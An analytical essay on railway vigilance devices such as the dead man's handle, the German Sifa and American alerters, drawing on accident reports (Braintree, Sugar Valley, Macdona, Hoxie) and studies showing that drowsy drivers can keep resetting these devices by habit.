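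At about six in the morning on December 10, 2015, a Red Line subway train with some 50 passengers left Braintree, south of Boston. The operator controlled power and braking with a single handle, which he had to keep pressed down. According to the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority's *Final Report #A15-367* (2016), he wanted to put his gloves on. He set the handle to full power, wrapped the cord of the public address microphone around it twice, and wedged the cord so that it held the handle down.

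About 300 feet beyond the station, a signalling fault sent the train a code to stop and stay stopped. The operator radioed the control centre and got permission to use the emergency bypass, which overrides such codes. The switch was on the outside of the train, at the front. He climbed out without removing the cord or setting the handbrake.

The handle was still at full power, and only the stop code was holding the train. When he turned the switch, the train set off without him, cutting his leg, and accelerated to 25 miles an hour, the most the bypass allowed. He later wrote that the cab light was off and that he had forgotten about the cord after talking to the dispatcher.

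He walked back to the station and told an inspector, who called the control centre. Staff there cut the power to one section of track after another and told the driver of the train ahead not to stop at stations. The runaway coasted to a halt after about 5.5 miles. Passengers who opened the cab found nobody in it, and one of them used the radio to ask whether anyone was there. No passenger was hurt. The control centre staff acted much faster than their counterparts at Waterfall, but they also had a witness who could tell them exactly what had happened.

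The MBTA tested whether the handle was uncomfortable and decided that it wasn't. Holding it down took 3.5 to 5 pounds of force, far below the 18 pounds or more that an arm can comfortably sustain. Operators said they could switch hands, and the longest run between stations was about eight minutes. These findings seem right, but they don't address the operator's motive. He wanted both hands free for a few seconds, which even a light handle prevents.

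The cord was dangerous because it stayed in place after the operator no longer needed it. While he sat in the cab pulling on his gloves, he could still have stopped the train himself, but a few minutes later he was standing in front of it. In Sacramento that February, a mechanic had similarly bypassed the dead man's control on a light rail train to trace a fault and then stepped off. CBS News reported that the empty train left the yard and derailed.

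### Whether discipline or redesign helped

The MBTA fired the operator, and the day after the incident it issued an order reminding staff never to tamper with safety equipment. It also decided to require an official to be present whenever an operator uses the bypass, and the dispatcher to talk the operator through each step, including the handbrake. The general manager said in a statement carried by CBS News' *Red Line Driver* that the MBTA had put new procedures in place within a week. In its own report, dated eleven weeks after the incident, the MBTA still described the bypass order as a draft.

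The second person is the most useful of these changes because he can notice a forgotten cord or handbrake. The reminder was unlikely to achieve much. In November 2014, another MBTA operator, on a different line, failed to set a handbrake, and his streetcar rolled into the one behind it and injured ten passengers. The authority responded by instructing that operator again, which could do little to help the operator at Braintree thirteen months later.

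Discipline is also difficult because supervisors rarely see the offence. The MBTA noted that the handle sits below window level, so inspectors could check it only from stations, from passing trains, or by riding in the cab. In Canada, engineers stopped blocking the pedal whenever a supervisor climbed aboard. Cameras would avoid this problem, and the MBTA ordered them for all its new Red and Orange Line cars. For existing cars, it promised only to study cameras, a handle that was harder to tie down, and a bypass switch inside the cab.

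Nobody seems to have counted how often operators tied down the handle before or after these measures, so their effect is unknown. The Red Line had further runaways in 2022, two of them near Braintree, and federal officials ordered a safety stand-down. But according to GBH's *FTA orders immediate MBTA safety standdown* (2022), those incidents raised questions about disabled trains and faulty brakes, so they aren't evidence either way about tampering.

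In Canada, CN said it had tried strict supervision, but inspectors still found one pedal in seven disabled on the locomotives they checked. CN had hardly tried discipline, since it left first offences off the record, and the regulator preferred persuading railways to prosecuting them. The inspection results therefore don't prove that discipline can't work. The Hinton inquiry wanted dismissal and prosecution for anyone who disabled a safety device, and prosecution for railways that tolerated it.

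The inquiry put at least as much emphasis on replacing the pedal, a change that would work without anyone having to catch offenders. A weight can't operate a reset safety control, and crews have much less reason to try one, since an engineer who has to touch a control every minute or so can move his feet and stand up in between. The inquiry heard some evidence that crews could bypass this device as well, but judged it effective and much harder to tamper with. It recommended that the regulator stop accepting the pedal as a safety device. Conrail was making the same change in 1989, but most of its locomotives still had pedals, and the NTSB told it to move faster. Neither railway's programme addressed Tepas's other concern, that an engineer might press the right button in his sleep.

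## The German experiments on drivers who answered the device while drowsy

Donald Tepas judged from the movement alone that a sleeping engineer could work the acknowledgement pedal at Thompsontown. Researchers at the University of Marburg in West Germany had already tested a similar idea by recording the brain waves of people operating a Sifa, the German vigilance device. They had noticed that drivers on long night runs seemed to be drowsy fairly often, yet the Sifa hardly ever had to stop a train.

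### The Sifa cycle

Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, describe the cycle that the German Federal Railway used:

1. For up to 30 seconds, the driver holds a pedal, button or lever down and nothing happens. If he releases it and presses it again in that time, the cycle starts afresh.
2. At 30 seconds, a lamp comes on.
3. At 32.5 seconds, a horn sounds as well.
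4. At 35 seconds, if he still has not let go, the device stops the train.

He can't just leave the control up, because a release of more than 5 seconds also triggers the emergency brakes.

The rules for trains that cross borders are almost identical. The International Union of Railways' *Conditions to be fulfilled by automatic vigilance devices used in international traffic* (2001) allows 30 seconds of unbroken pressure, up to 2.5 seconds more before a warning sound, and up to another 2.5 before emergency braking, with a tolerance of 15 percent. If the device loses power, the brakes go on. After it stops a train, the driver has to do something besides work the pedal, such as release the brakes, so that a reflex press can't cancel the stop. These rules were still being used in 2025, when Gandolfo, a Hamburg engineering student, designed a new Sifa to meet them in *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung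 und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems am Beispiel einer Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*.

The cycle takes little more than half as long as the British one, so a Sifa at Waterfall would have started braking roughly half a minute before the train reached the signal near the curve. The Sifa is a good device for a driver who has collapsed, but the Marburg group wanted to know what it did when a driver was only half awake.

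### What drivers did in the cab

Peter and colleagues first interviewed about 50 train drivers informally. The researchers didn't press drivers who seemed to regard a subject as a professional taboo, so the answers probably understate how often drivers dozed.

Even so, the drivers were fairly frank. They ranked shift work as the greatest strain of the job, followed closely by monotony. They said that deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly frequent. Some described drivers who shut their eyes, snored or let their heads drop, yet still released the control a few times unprompted before the horn first sounded. All said that practice made the task easier. After a couple of days they worked the Sifa "instinctively", and after some months it was "second nature".

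The drivers also said that most emergency stops happened at low speed or during shunting, when other work made it harder to operate the pedal on time. If so, the Sifa mostly stopped drivers who were awake and busy, and seldom drowsy ones on fast night trains.

Observations in the cab helped explain this. Most drivers released the control in a steady rhythm of their own, every 10 to 20 seconds, even while concentrating on something else. This was well within the 30-second limit, so the lamp rarely came on. In an earlier report from the same project, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977), Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues had already concluded that this spontaneous rhythm let drivers operate the device correctly at low levels of alertness.

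Most drivers preferred the pedal to the hand controls, but using it kept them in an uncomfortable position for hours. Older drivers complained of backache and leg pain, and some blamed the pedal for their varicose veins.

### The silent chamber

To find out what was happening in drivers' brains, the researchers needed people who were drowsy but could still work a pedal. After trying several arrangements on themselves, other volunteers and professional drivers, they settled on a 160-minute session in a dark, silent chamber. A much shorter session did not make people drowsy enough, and a much longer one put too many under needless stress.

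In each session, the participant first had to tell several uneventful video recordings apart, a deliberately dull task. After that, the participant only had to work an original Sifa pedal with closed eyes. A simulator ran the normal cycle, with an original horn at 85 decibels. Electrodes measured brain waves, eye movements and heartbeat, and a tape recorded these along with every release of the pedal.

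Brain waves slow down as a person falls asleep. Someone who is awake and relaxed with closed eyes mostly produces alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles per second. In drowsiness and light sleep, theta waves replace them, at about 3 to 7 cycles. Light sleep also produces sleep spindles, short bursts at 12 to 14 cycles. The researchers could use these markers to check how sleepy someone was in the seconds before each release.

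Peter and colleagues published sample recordings from this set-up. In one, the participant spent long stretches in deep drowsiness and light sleep but still released the pedal at intervals far shorter than 20 seconds and received no warnings.

The group then tested twelve experienced train drivers in the chamber. All twelve operated the Sifa without major errors, although their brain waves showed large drops in alertness.

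### A brief awakening, timed to the pedal

The recordings show that the participants woke for a moment, worked the pedal, and then sank back toward sleep. Shortly before a release, slow brain waves gave way to fast ones, at 14 to 30 cycles per second, and then to alpha waves. The same sequence appeared when the horn woke somebody. The alpha waves peaked several seconds after the release, and alertness often fell again before the next one.

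Peter and colleagues proposed that drivers learn to answer the device while drowsy. The horn is unpleasant and an emergency stop is worse, so a driver who has heard the horn repeatedly may come to rouse himself just in time to avoid it. With practice, he wakes in rhythm with the device, without needing the lamp or horn, but this only interrupts his drowsiness.

If the awakening is learned, people who have never used a Sifa should be worse at it. The Marburg group later compared the twelve train drivers with twelve truck drivers who had no experience of the device. Nine of the train drivers reached light sleep at least once, against four of the truck drivers. With groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Yet only the truck drivers made errors serious enough to have stopped a train, three in all. The train drivers also set off the horn significantly less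 relative to how often they fell into light sleep.

The pattern of warnings fits the learning explanation quite well. When only slightly drowsy, the truck drivers set off the horn less than the train drivers did, but once theta waves appeared, they set it off more. Practice seems to have helped drivers avoid the warning most at the depth of drowsiness that the railway would most want to detect, so the Sifa was less sensitive to the train drivers it was meant to monitor. However, the two groups differed in more than their experience with the pedal. For example, train drivers may have been more used to dozing in short snatches. A stronger test would have trained some of the truck drivers to use the pedal and then tested them again.

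Each awakening also took some effort. When a release interrupted light sleep, the driver's heart rate rose, peaking after he had already worked the pedal. The researchers regarded this as stress the task did not require, and found that professional experience did not reduce it. In their view, the repeated effort of coming back from drowsiness tires a driver on a monotonous run more than the monotony does.

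### Why a regular, unmistakable signal is a poor test

Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured sustained attention by having people watch for signals that are rare, random in timing and barely noticeable. The people tested have to keep watching because a signal may come during any lapse, and their scores fall as their attention declines.

The Sifa's deadline always comes after the same interval, so a driver can prepare for it and neglect everything in between. The horn is also loud enough to wake people, so it produces the alertness it was supposed to check for. A driver who dozes for half a minute and wakes at the horn has two and a half seconds to lift one foot, and then counts as fit for another 30 seconds, during which a train at 120 km/h covers a kilometre.

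Signals on the track come at irregular intervals, and a driver who is drowsy when one appears may miss it. A record of perfect Sifa operation is therefore weak evidence that a driver was paying attention. The device may still keep some drivers from falling more deeply asleep, but the chamber experiments can't show how much it helps, because everyone in them was working the pedal.

Operators have continued to claim that responding to the device shows alertness. Rail Cargo's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*, a freight company's public explainer, describes the release every 30 seconds as showing that drivers are "awake and alert whilst at work". The Marburg evidence supports only the claim that a driver was awake at the moment of release.

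### What the chamber left out

The participants kept their eyes closed to avoid disturbing the recordings, and the room was much duller than any locomotive, so the experiment can't show how often real drivers get this drowsy. But a handful of clear cases is enough to show that the Sifa may fail to detect it when they do. The group wrote that its first recordings did not allow general conclusions.

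A more serious gap is that nobody in the chamber was driving. Peter and colleagues left out a driving task because they would not have known whether people were putting their effort into the driving or the pedal. But this let participants give the pedal whatever alertness they had left. It also meant they never directly tested whether a drowsy person who was keeping up with the Sifa would miss a signal. Instead, they judged a proper reaction to anything unexpected "extremely improbable" in that state, which is plausible.

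In earlier work that partly fills the gap, the group had people drive cars at night on monotonous roads with a simulated Sifa on board, while an experimenter and a camera monitored the driving. The driving got markedly worse and the drivers' brain waves showed lapses, but even untrained people operated the Sifa satisfactorily. The group could not run the same experiment on locomotives because of technical problems and a lack of support from the railway authorities. In France, Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi studied the question with a simulated train drive, comparing brain waves with the use of a dead man's pedal (*Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations*, 1989).

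Reports from other countries are consistent with the Marburg results but much less rigorous. *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis (Aboukhalil, 2006), reports that American engineers press the reset switch so regularly that they go on doing so when drowsy or lightly asleep. It also repeats anecdotes of engineers making the same movement at home in bed. If those are true, the habit can persist even without the brief awakening that the German recordings show.

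### Drivers who were awake and still did not take in the warning

A Sifa lamp indicates only that the driver must release the pedal, whereas an agent's request for approval contains information the human is supposed to understand before answering. The closer railway precedent is a warning about the signal ahead, which a driver acknowledges by pressing a button. Even alert drivers can press it without taking in the warning.

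Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004), in *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD* (signal passed at danger), studied how trains come to pass red signals. They combined databases of past incidents with fieldwork and found that drivers sometimes used their equipment quite differently from how its designers had imagined.

An Italian case that very probably comes from this research shows how that can happen. Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021), in *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*, retell it from Wreathall, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Human Factors Considerations in the Evaluation of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control*. A device in the cab predicted what the next signal would show and sounded an alarm if it would be restrictive. Often the signal had cleared by the time the train got there, so the alarm was wrong. The alarm also sounded the same for a stop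 signal as for a signal to prepare to stop, and the driver acknowledged both with the same button.

Experienced drivers learned to have a finger ready whenever they entered a new section of track. They cancelled the alarm without checking the display, and some then drove past a red signal that they had formally acknowledged. They had learned from false alarms that the warning usually didn't matter, and they could cancel it without finding out whether it mattered this time. The recommended remedies were more accurate warnings, with a different sound and a different button for each kind of signal.

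British drivers behaved similarly with the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab before a restrictive signal and brakes the train if the driver does not acknowledge it. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues cite a survey of 277 drivers in which 56 percent admitted to having acknowledged an alarm automatically at least once, although only 2 percent said they did so daily. Both figures may be too low, since people often fail to notice what they do automatically. Data recorders on trains showed that some drivers started to press the button before the alarm sounded.

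Experience may not always make this worse. The same review describes a British study in which more experienced drivers took much longer to respond to the horn, possibly because they had learned to check the signal first. A very quick acknowledgement may therefore be a better warning sign than a slow one.

### Random timing and questions that need thought

Nobody seems to have published a railway trial of random timing as a way to stop drivers from responding by learned rhythm. Random timing alone would also have a limited effect. If a Sifa's lamp came on at a random moment between 20 and 40 seconds after the last release, a driver who let go every 15 seconds out of habit would never see it. The designers would also have to make the device ignore releases that come before the lamp, and then every driver, however alert, would have to respond to every prompt. A loud horn would still wake drivers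 who had dozed off.

Other proposals would change the response instead of the timing. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues describe a 1998 suggestion for the British warning system, in which the driver would press a "clear" or "caution" button to match the signal ahead. The driver would have to look at the signal to choose correctly, as the crew at Hinton had to before they could name it over the radio. Belgium used a roughly similar system. But on a line where nearly every signal is clear, pressing "clear" could easily become a habit too.

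The US regulator began a project in the 1990s to modify existing alerters so that dozing engineers could not reset them. It approved money for a prototype, but the contractor pulled out because it saw no market. Railways were expecting a system that would keep trains apart automatically, and the regulator decided not to fund the alerter further. The NTSB thought the new system would spread too slowly, and in 1999 it asked for a "cognitive alerter", one that a reflex could not reset, on every locomotive running on lines without automatic separation.

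Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*, tested a similar idea. Four university students each sat through one daytime and one night-time session of four or eight hours while doing tasks that measured their alertness. They had a conventional locomotive alerter in one session and a device that set them a simple mental task in the other. Those who had the mental task at night had their eyes closed less of the time, and those who had it by day reacted faster.

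This evidence is encouraging but very thin. Each student used one device by day and the other by night, so the night-time comparison is between different people, presumably two against two. Two students who happened to cope well with late nights could have produced the whole result. The experiment also measured only whether a mental task keeps people awake. A device that does this well could still be bad at detecting drowsiness from wrong or missing answers.

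Thinking about a prompt also takes attention away from the track. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues discuss a reminder device that required British drivers to make an active response about the signal. It could raise their alertness, but it also added to their workload and drew their eyes down into the cab. A question too hard to answer out of habit might distract a driver just when he most needs to look out of the window. Some researchers have instead tried to observe the driver's state without asking for a response. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested cameras and eye-tracking glasses on nine engineers in a simulator, but both systems lost track of the eyes too often to be reliable.

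## American alerters from 1990 to 2005: what accidents and simulators showed

Two and a half years after the Thompsontown collision, another American freight engineer apparently fell asleep while approaching a red signal. His locomotive had a working alerter, and he survived and testified about it.

### Sugar Valley, 1990

Soon after 3 a.m. on August 9, 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train pulled into a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, to let a local freight train pass on the main track. It ran past a red signal at the far end of the siding and hit the local almost head-on. Three of the seven crew members died.

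NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) reports that the engineer remembered calling out the stop signal to his conductor, who repeated it. The next thing he remembered was seeing the signal and the other train's headlight in front of him, and he put the brakes into emergency. The only explanation he could think of was that he had nodded off in between. He had been awake for about 17 and a half hours. He normally worked nights but had just spent three nights at home, and the board thought this change of routine had made him more likely to fall asleep.

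At speeds between 3 and 40 miles an hour, the alerter on his locomotive gave no warning for 60 seconds after each reset. A light then flashed faster and faster for about 10 seconds, and a whistle sounded for 10 more. Penalty braking began 87 to 90 seconds after the last reset. Above 40 miles an hour, the quiet period in seconds was 2,400 divided by the speed, or 48 seconds at 50 miles an hour.

The engineer testified that the alerter went off about halfway through the siding and that he reset it. That was probably a little over two minutes before the collision. According to the event recorder, he then opened the throttle fully and eased it back twice, the last time about 2,500 feet before the collision. Each movement restarted the alerter's timer. The recorder shows no further control movements until the emergency braking.

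The NTSB believed that the engineer had reset the alerter once more in that last stretch, possibly without waking up. A warning was due 60 seconds after the last throttle movement, when the train would have covered 2,376 feet, slightly less than the distance to the collision. The alerter had not stopped the train, so he must have responded to the warning. The board thought he could have seen the flashing light through closed eyelids and touched a console switch by reflex, as Tepas had said a sleeper might. In a letter to the federal regulator, the NTSB concluded that this alerter was better than earlier ones but still so easy to reset that an engineer could do it without conscious thought.

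The board's figures don't support this reasoning. The engineer braked 361 feet before the collision point, only about 55 seconds after he last moved the throttle, so the warning light was not yet due. Penalty braking was not due for another half a minute, so the fact that the alerter hadn't stopped the train is no evidence that anyone had reset it. The distances are approximate, and an error of a few hundred feet could mean the light came on just before he braked. But the only warning anyone described answering came halfway through the siding, and nobody knows how alert the engineer was then.

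The collision is better evidence that the alerter's interval was too long. In sight tests the next day, crews could see the red signal from 1,385 feet. If the engineer did call out the signal before falling asleep, he slept for at most 35 seconds. An alerter that waits 60 seconds cannot detect a lapse that short, and the German Sifa, with its 35-second cycle, would have detected it only by chance.

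The accident also shows that a throttle movement is weak evidence of alertness. The engineer seems to have been adjusting the throttle to hold the siding's 25-mile-an-hour limit when he should have been preparing to stop. The board thought an alert engineer would have closed the throttle and coasted. When the railway tried this with a similar train, the train stopped about 200 feet short of the signal without any braking. The engineer was awake enough to control his speed but perhaps not to plan a stop, and every adjustment gave him another 60 seconds before the alerter would prompt him for a response.

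Calling out the signal didn't help at Sugar Valley either. The two men in the cab apparently named the signal correctly and then went past it. The conductor could have stopped the train himself, but the board thought he was either distracted or asleep. A correct answer is good evidence that someone was paying attention when he gave it, but in this case that attention may have lasted only a few seconds.

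### Macdona, 2004

Just after 5 a.m. on June 28, 2004, a Union Pacific freight train hit the side of a BNSF train that was pulling into a siding at Macdona, Texas. A punctured tank car released chlorine gas, which killed the Union Pacific conductor and two people in a nearby house.

NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23* (2006) attributes the collision to crew fatigue. The engineer remembered nothing of the trip. Both men had worked more than 60 hours in the previous week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Over the Long Haul, Fatigue Kills*. The Lawrence Journal-World's news report *NTSB* says that the engineer had been on the job for 37 of 55 hours shortly before the collision and that the crew was probably asleep.

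Yet somebody was working the controls until shortly before the collision. The train passed a flashing yellow signal, which meant it should be ready to stop at the second signal ahead. It then passed a steady yellow at 46 miles an hour. The limit there was 30, and the engineer said he normally slowed to about 10. Over the next two minutes he eased the throttle back, sounded the horn three times and eased the throttle back again. About 25 seconds later, still doing 44 miles an hour, the train ran past the red signal and into the other train.

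Sounding the horn is the most revealing of these actions because it shows that the engineer kept up at least one habit while failing to respond to three signals. He told a public hearing that he habitually sounded the horn three times as he came out of the curve at the Macdona siding, to warn anyone near the track. Earlier in the trip, he had driven over two road crossings without sounding it, although the rules required him to. He also left his headlight on full as he passed the front of the BNSF train, when he should have dimmed it.

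Moving the throttle or sounding the horn would normally reset an alerter. With the Sugar Valley timings, an alerter would have given no warning until about 55 seconds after the last throttle movement, and the train crashed in less than half that time. An alerter could have intervened only earlier. At one point the recorder data show 82 seconds between throttle movements, with the train moving at about 21 miles an hour. If the engineer touched nothing else in that time, the alerter would have flashed and then whistled, but his next throttle movement would have reset it about five seconds before it applied the brakes.

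The engineer may have been asleep when he moved the controls, awake but too tired to take in the signals, or dozing and waking by turns, and an event recorder can't distinguish between these. In all three cases the movements were poor evidence of attention, and an engineer who is driving badly may still satisfy an American alerter just by moving the controls.

### Locomotives without an alerter

The NTSB has been more optimistic about alerters after collisions in which the locomotive didn't have one. At about 2:15 a.m. on July 2, 1997, a Union Pacific freight train went through a siding near Delia, Kansas, past the red signal at the end, and into the side of another freight train. The engineer died. The NTSB concluded that he had probably fallen asleep in the siding and that an alerter might have helped him stay awake.

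The main evidence for this is that the train took 9 minutes and 24 seconds to travel between the signals at the two ends of the siding, which is enough time for six complete alerter cycles with the Sugar Valley timings. If the engineer had failed to respond in any one of them, the train would have stopped. The board added that the outcome depended on when he fell asleep and how the railway had set the timer.

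The crew of the other train flashed their headlight and called him repeatedly on the radio, but he didn't answer. He possibly woke when they sounded their horn, because he then dimmed his headlight, as engineers do when they meet another train. But he didn't brake. The horn may have woken him just enough to make a routine response, which is what the board feared an engineer would do when an alerter sounded.

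At Anding, Mississippi, in 2005, a freight train whose leading locomotive had no alerter ran past a stop signal and hit another train. The board's investigators again judged that an alerter might have prevented the collision. They thought it unlikely that an engineer could have reset one by reflex four or five times in a row.

How convincing this is depends on whether each reset is independent of the others. If it is, a dozing engineer with an even chance of answering any one warning by reflex would get through five in a row only about once in 32 attempts. With a nine-in-ten chance each time, he would get through all five more often than not. But if some engineers have learned to rouse themselves to answer the device, as the Marburg drivers seem to have done, the resets aren't independent, because an engineer who can do it once can keep doing it. The Marburg drivers had long experience with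 their device, whereas an American engineer who usually resets the alerter just by driving may have had much less practice at answering its warnings.

The board's two positions are compatible. An alerter might well have prevented the accidents at Delia and Anding, even if some engineers can reset one while asleep. These cases can't show how many engineers can do this, or how often they do.

### The 1990 simulator test

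A simulator should be a better place to find out, since researchers can put the same person in the same situation with and without the device. Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System*, did this for the federal regulator. They recruited 16 working engineers from the Soo Line, put them in a full-size locomotive cab in Chicago, and showed them a film of track they normally drove. Each engineer was to make four runs of about 90 minutes over two days.

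The new alerter came with a foot pedal that rang the bell, blew the horn and, when pressed all the way down, applied the emergency brakes. The model it replaced reset whenever the engineer touched it, so someone could defeat it by wiring it to the engineer's seat. A computer scored each run on braking, throttle use, the forces between the cars and whether the engineer sounded the horn at crossings.

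The alerter made almost no difference to the scores, which averaged 80.5 percent without it and 79.8 percent with it. Rest made almost no difference either, as rested engineers averaged 80.2 percent and unrested ones 80.1. The alerter sounded or flashed about 15 times a run for rested engineers and 17 times for unrested ones. Both groups usually responded within two or three seconds, and nobody triggered penalty braking.

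Rohter and Jacobius set out to supply data for others to analyse, and they did not judge whether the alerter worked. That would have been hard to judge because the unrested engineers weren't very tired. The plan had been to test them straight after a shift, but the engineers' reading of the law on working hours ruled that out, so "unrested" came to mean having done at least four hours of work or simulator driving. An alerter makes little difference to people who are already awake, and these engineers had 103 road crossings to keep them busy.

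The comparison was also weaker than it looks. According to the detailed scores, only eight of the 16 engineers drove both with and without the alerter. Those eight averaged 82.2 percent without it and 80.1 percent with it, and one man accounted for about half of the gap. The gap could be due to chance, or the new equipment could have been slightly distracting. The scores measured how well the engineers handled a train, which is only loosely related to whether the alerter would have detected an engineer falling asleep.

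Of the 14 engineers who gave an opinion on the alerter, 11 thought that the light did or would help them stay alert. The only one who objected said it would be useless for engineers who didn't care about staying awake and a nuisance for those who did. He overlooked engineers who care but fall asleep anyway, as seems to have happened at Sugar Valley.

### The 2024 pilot

More than thirty years later, the regulator paid for a study of whether engineers stop responding to alarms they hear too often, a related problem that psychologists call habituation. For *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) put nine engineers in a simulator for up to six hours each and analysed more than 43 hours of video.

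Their test relied on a known feature of habituation. After people grow used to a repeated sound, hearing an unfamiliar one makes them respond normally to the old one again for a while. The researchers therefore played unfamiliar tones at intervals along the route. An engineer who was becoming habituated should have answered the alerter more and more slowly, then sped up after each tone.

The engineers did not respond faster after a strange tone. The last response before the tone took 3.52 seconds and the first one after it took 3.75, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average across all 288 measured responses to the alerter was 3.66 seconds, excluding the first engineer, whose session served as a trial run. No engineer let the alerter apply the brakes. Ozdemir and colleagues reported observing no habituation and recommended a larger study on real locomotives.

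The experimenters were right to read little into the result. A laptop that reminded them to play the dispatcher was audible over the radio, so each engineer heard 10 or more extra strange sounds and may never have had time to become habituated. The engineers were also driving an unfamiliar route under partly unfamiliar rules, with researchers watching. Several said they were more attentive than on a normal day.

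The timing is also difficult to interpret because the simulator's alerter began with a silent countdown on a screen and made no sound for the first five seconds. The engineers took an average of 3.66 seconds to press the button, so they typically responded before there was anything to hear. The study therefore measured their responses to a display at least as much as their responses to a sound.

This experiment would have missed the problem that worried the NTSB, however well it was run. Ozdemir and colleagues looked for habituation in the form of slower responses, but an engineer who resets the alerter by reflex may respond quickly every time, like the drivers who cancelled the British warning horn almost as it began. He would count as showing no habituation. To detect him, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of his state, such as the brain recordings used in Marburg,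 or a signal that he had to notice for himself. They also excluded every occasion on which an engineer answered the alerter by moving another control, the kind of reset that mattered at Macdona.

### Why accident reports cannot give a success rate

Investigators see only the cases that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often alerters work. Calculating that would require knowing how many times engineers with alerters have stopped responding, and in how many of those cases the device woke them or stopped the train.

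The Federal Railroad Administration's *65 Main-Track Train Collisions, 1997 through 2002* (2006) covers collisions in which a train went further than its crew had authority to go, for example by passing a stop signal. A group of railway, union and government experts reviewed them and found that reduced alertness was a possible factor in 19 of the 65. The review helps in judging how much fatigue matters in collisions, but it can't show how many tired crews an alerter saved, because it includes only trains that crashed.

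Accident reports alone cannot show how effective an alerter is. Suppose that engineers on locomotives with alerters doze off 1,000 times in a year. If the alerter rescues 990 of them and the other ten crash, investigators will write ten reports about collisions with a working alerter. If it rescues only 500, another 490 happen to wake up before they reach a red signal, and the remaining ten crash, investigators will write the same ten reports, although the alerter is 99 percent effective in the first case and 50 percent effective in the second.

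Collisions without an alerter have the opposite bias. After a crash like the one at Delia, with a sleeping engineer and nine minutes to spare, anyone who asks whether an alerter would have helped will nearly always conclude that it might have. Nobody investigates the cases in which an engineer without an alerter dozed off in a siding and woke in time unaided.

The uneventful cases also leave little trace. In 1990, the event recorders on the two locomotives at Sugar Valley held 48 hours of data, and one on the local train held only eight. If an engineer fell asleep, woke to the whistle and carried on, the evidence would normally disappear within two days, and he would have little reason to report it.

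Railways could have kept better records even then, because the alerter in the 1990 simulator test came with a system that logged the time and place of every warning and penalty brake application for supervisors to review later. Such logs from a whole fleet would give a count of penalty applications in service. The two simulator studies recorded none, but engineers tend to stay awake when they know they are taking part in an experiment.

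A count of penalty applications would still need careful interpretation because it would include engineers who were awake but busy with something else. According to the German drivers, such cases account for most Sifa stops. The count would also omit engineers whom the light or whistle woke in time, who may be the alerter's greatest success. The length of each warning would be more informative. An engineer who usually answers the light within three seconds but lets the whistle run for eight at 4 a.m. was probably not fully awake.

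The most direct evidence would come from comparing collision rates per mile for locomotives with and without the device. Canadian National was in a good position to do this in 1985, when about a quarter of its locomotives had the reset safety control. The trains compared would have to run on similar routes at similar hours, since a railway may well put its newest equipment on its busiest lines. Collisions are also rare, so even a large railway might need many years of data. The field study that Ozdemir and colleagues recommend could produce evidence sooner if it filmed engineers on regular night runs and counted the times they closed their eyes and still reset the alerter.

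## Hoxie, 2014: an automatic horn that reset the alerter

At Macdona, a tired engineer made movements that an alerter would have registered as signs of attention. Ten years later at Hoxie, Arkansas, an automatic horn kept resetting an alerter after the engineer pressed a pedal once.

At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train ran past a red signal where two main tracks narrow to one and hit a northbound freight train head-on. The southbound engineer and conductor died, and the northbound crew were seriously injured. The collision derailed 55 cars. A tank car of alcohol burned, and fire chiefs evacuated about 500 people as a precaution.

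### One press of the pedal

American trains have to sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one before a public road crossing. On many locomotives the engineer can sound each blast by hand or use a horn sequencer, which sounds the pattern automatically. According to ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015), one push of a foot pedal started the sequencer on the southbound train, and it repeated the pattern until somebody pushed the pedal again.

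Sounding the horn is one of the ordinary driving actions that reset an American alerter. On this train, every blast reset the alerter as if the engineer had acted again, although only the first followed directly from anything he did. If each pattern took about 20 seconds, four minutes of horn blasts would have reset the timer about 50 times.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a safety advisory to freight railroads, traces the fault to a series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives that had been wired this way at the factory more than 20 years earlier. The agency confirmed the fault by testing another locomotive from the series. Presumably nobody had noticed because an engineer who is awake turns the horn off after the crossing, so the extra resets last only a few seconds.

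### The last five minutes

The crash destroyed the data recorder on the leading locomotive, so investigators worked from a recorder and a camera on the locomotive behind it. The table's times for the yellow signal and the road crossing are estimates based on their distances from the point of collision, and they assume a constant speed of 45 miles an hour, the train's final speed.

| Time before the collision | What happened on the southbound train |
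|---|---|
| 4 min 53 s | The engineer started the horn sequencer |
| During the next 4 min 6 s | He moved the throttle once |
| About 1 min 36 s | The train passed a yellow signal, meaning "prepare to stop" |
| About 1 min | It went over the road crossing at Hickory |
| 44 or 47 s | He turned the horn off |
| Shortly before impact | The train passed the red signal |

The southbound train had also passed a flashing yellow signal before the steady one, and it was gradually gaining speed instead of slowing down. Neither train had its air brakes on when they collided, according to Imboden Live's *recommendations handed down by ntsb* (2015). The northbound engineer saw the other train's headlights but could not judge its distance or speed.

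The advisory gives the gap between the end of the horn and the collision as 44 seconds, but 4 minutes 53 seconds minus 4 minutes 6 seconds is 47 seconds. The track distances fit both figures, since each puts the end of the horn a little beyond the Hickory crossing, where the advisory places it. The engineer may have pressed the pedal 47 seconds before the collision and the last blast ended three seconds later, but this is a guess. The difference hardly matters, because the alerter's interval at that speed was 53 seconds, so the collision came before the first warning was due in either case.

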